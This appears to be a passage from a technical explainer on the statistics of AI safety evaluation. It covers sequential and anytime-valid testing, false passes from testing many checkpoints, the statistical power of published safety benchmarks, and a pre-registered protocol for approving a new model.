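A developer who checks the results during testing and stops at the first significant one has several chances to pass the model by luck. In a one-sided 5% test with no true improvement, the chance of a false pass at some point is about 8% with two equally spaced checks, 13% with five and 17% with ten, and it keeps rising with more checks.

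Group-sequential methods, which are common in drug trials, control the overall false-pass rate by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single-look test would. The O'Brien–Fleming rule sets a very high threshold at first and lowers it at later looks. With five equally spaced looks and an overall 5% false-pass rate, the thresholds are 3.92, 2.77, 2.26, 1.96 and 1.75 standard errors. The maximum sample needs to be only a few percent larger than in a single-look test. For A at level 4, the chance that testing can stop after three fifths of the data is nearly 40%.

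These thresholds can replace 1.645 in the minimum t test. The evaluator declares dominance if every level passes at the same look. The overall false-pass rate stays at 5%, because the evaluator can falsely declare dominance only if a level with no improvement passes its own sequential test. But the first look would include only about eight critical harms from the old model and four from A, so the evaluator should use exact thresholds for that look or start later.

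Group-sequential tests require a schedule of looks at the data, whereas anytime-valid tests let the evaluator look after every output and stop at any point. Ordinary dominance tests can't be used this way. When Arnold and colleagues continuously monitored three standard tests of the null hypothesis of dominance in simulations, the false-alarm rates of all three soon exceeded 5% and kept rising.

The anytime-valid test stayed below 5% and detected a real violation after an average of 117 pairs of observations, compared with 126 for the fastest standard test. The violation was large, with a gap between the curves of up to 10 percentage points, so these numbers don't apply to rare harms. But this kind of test would be useful after release, when a developer wants to know as soon as possible if the new model is worse at some severity level.

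Establishing an improvement in critical harm takes more samples. In the betting test described earlier, the gambler at level 4 would typically need about 35,000 rounds to reach $20 against A, even with the best possible stakes. A single test at a fixed sample size needs about 16,000 outputs per model for a 50% chance of passing.

*Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing* (Howard and Ramdas, 2019) provides a confidence sequence that can track the whole harm distribution. A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals, updated after each output, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The paper's band for all quantiles at once is about twice as wide as the usual band for a fixed sample size. After 10,000 outputs, it extends about 2.7 percentage points above and below the sample's cumulative distribution curve,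 which is far too wide to measure a harm rate of 0.1%.

The intervals are much narrower if the evaluator chooses one quantile in advance. Suppose the harm score is money lost, and the developer wants to know the loss that one output in 1,000 exceeds. After 100,000 outputs, the true value lies between the loss that 15 in 10,000 sampled outputs exceed and the loss that 5 in 10,000 exceed. Measured in probability, this interval is about 17 times narrower than the band for all quantiles.

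Testing for dominance directly takes fewer samples than waiting for the two models' bands to separate. In simulations by Arnold and colleagues, their own test found a violation after about 110 observations, while tests based on bands for the whole curve took 390 to 3,800.

Red-teamers often choose their next prompt based on what has worked so far. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends anytime-valid methods to such audits, so testers don't have to fix the sampling strategy or the groups of prompts in advance. Switching to Bayesian statistics does not always make it safe to check results repeatedly. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent work on statistical inference, reports that Bayes factors are unaffected by stopping rules only under specific conditions.

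### Choosing among many checkpoints

During training, developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints. Testing all of them on the same data and releasing one that passes raises the chance of a false pass, as repeated looks do. If 20 checkpoints are no safer than the old model and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Checkpoints from the same training run usually behave alike, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

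Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 independent candidates that all slightly exceeded the allowed margin. Without a correction, the developer released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error allowance equally among the candidates reduced that rate to 3.0%, but it also increases the number of samples needed. A developer testing 20 checkpoints at 0.25% each needs 80,000 outputs per checkpoint to detect a halving of critical harm, up from 37,000 without the correction.

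Zhang and colleagues describe two procedures that need fewer samples. The developer can use separate development data to choose one checkpoint, then test only that one on new data at the full 5% significance level. Alternatively, the developer can use the development data to rank the checkpoints and test them in that order, each at the 5% level, stopping at the first failure. If the top-ranked checkpoint fails, none of the others can pass.

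If the chosen checkpoint fails, the developer keeps the old model and needs new test data for another attempt. New data limits the risk of a wrong approval to 5% per attempt, but the overall risk grows with each attempt. A developer who submits 12 models a year, none of them safer than the old one, has a 46% chance of getting at least one approved. A regulator should therefore ask how many attempts came before the successful one.

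Howard and Ramdas also give a method for choosing the best candidate. It keeps sampling the apparent leader and its closest rivals until their confidence limits separate, and in simulations it needed 5 to 50 times fewer samples than earlier methods. A developer could use it to find, for example, the checkpoint with the lowest 99th percentile of money lost, but would still have to show on new data that this checkpoint dominates the old model.

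### The sizes of published safety evaluations

Most published safety evaluations are much too small to support a dominance claim about rare harm. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) used 250 prompts, 25 for each of ten kinds of harm. *SafeStart* (2026) collected 1,416 responses per setting to study whether models become less safe when they run with fewer active components to save computing power.

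The table shows what such samples can detect when an evaluator compares two models on a yes-or-no measure of harm. It assumes independent responses, a one-sided 5% test and 80% power.

| Evaluation | Responses per model or setting | Lowest old-model rate at which a halving is detectable | 95% upper limit if no response is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras, one kind of harm | 25 | 66% | 11% |
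| Contreras, all prompts | 250 | 13% | 1.2% |
| Angell and colleagues, one answer per request | 313 | 11% | 1.0% |
| Abhishek and colleagues | 901 | 4.0% | 0.33% |
| *SafeStart* | 1,416 | 2.6% | 0.21% |

These samples are large enough for common harms. Contreras reports average safety scores from 52.4% to 86.2%, and 250 prompts are easily enough to distinguish models that far apart. But with only 25 prompts for each kind of harm, two models with scores in the middle of the scale would have to differ by about 33 percentage points to be reliably distinguished.

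Kaur's audit of eight test suites, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each, reached a similar conclusion. Half of the suites had adequate power to detect a drop from 8% to 4%. For a drop from 1% to 0.5%, power ranged from 15% to 59%. The suites at the two ends of that range don't measure harmful answers directly, since one checks for unnecessary refusals and the other uses multiple-choice questions. AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, had 23% and 19% power to detect the same drop.

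Some researchers already generate enough outputs but divide them among many comparisons. *SafeStart* reports 213,816 judged outputs, equivalent to 151 sets of 1,416. Dividing them between just two models would give each about 107,000, nearly three times what A needs at level 4. Angell and colleagues generated over 3 million outputs per model, but from only 313 requests. That is enough to compare models precisely on those requests, but not on harmful requests in general.

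Published results often omit the counts readers need to calculate what the results support. Kaur examined nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm measure with both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact number of trials. That measure, in Anthropic's document on Claude 2, was a harmful result on four of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate a 95% interval for the share of prompts with a harmful result (0.33% to 3.09%), but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

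### What to fix before testing

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators how they chose the sample size, how they handled multiple comparisons and early stopping, and which analyses they planned beforehand. Kaur wants developers to register such plans publicly before deciding on a release. The protocol below does this for New A, with a claim that covers the whole severity scale.

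| Decision | Plan for New A |
|---|---|
| Population | A random sample of real user requests, with both models running under their production safeguards. Each model answers every prompt once. |
| Scale and scoring | The five-point harm scale. A model judge scores all outputs, and people who don't know which model wrote them review every output it rates critical. Missing scores count against the new model. |
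| Range | Levels 1 to 4. |
| Null hypothesis | The new model is no better than the old one at one or more levels. The minimum t test applies, with an exact test at level 4. |
| Error rates | A 5% risk of falsely claiming dominance, and 80% power if critical harm falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. |
| Sample size | 45,000 prompts: 40,000 for the exact test, divided by the judge's 90% sensitivity and rounded up. |
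| Stopping rule | One analysis, after both models have answered all the prompts. |

The plan assumes that pairing does not reduce the sample needed, so the test will have more power if any of the same prompts provoke critical harm from both models. If the prompts include groups of near-copies, the developer has to multiply the sample size by the design effect. The developer should estimate the judge's sensitivity from labelled outputs of both models, and needs a larger sample if it is below 90%.

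Missing data can be common. In one *SafeStart* setting, a model gave no final answer in 162 of 1,416 responses. If even 0.1% of A's 45,000 outputs had no score, counting them all as critical would triple A's apparent rate of critical harm, and A would fail. An output without a score should therefore count as critical only if people can't score it either.

The protocol should also identify the exact checkpoint and state what happens if that checkpoint fails the test. Zhang and colleagues propose that the old model stay in use and that the developer record the failed attempt, the sample size and the test. A revised model would then need a new protocol and new prompts. Kaur suggests that independent bodies hold test prompts under controlled access, which would also prevent the developer from training a model on them between attempts.
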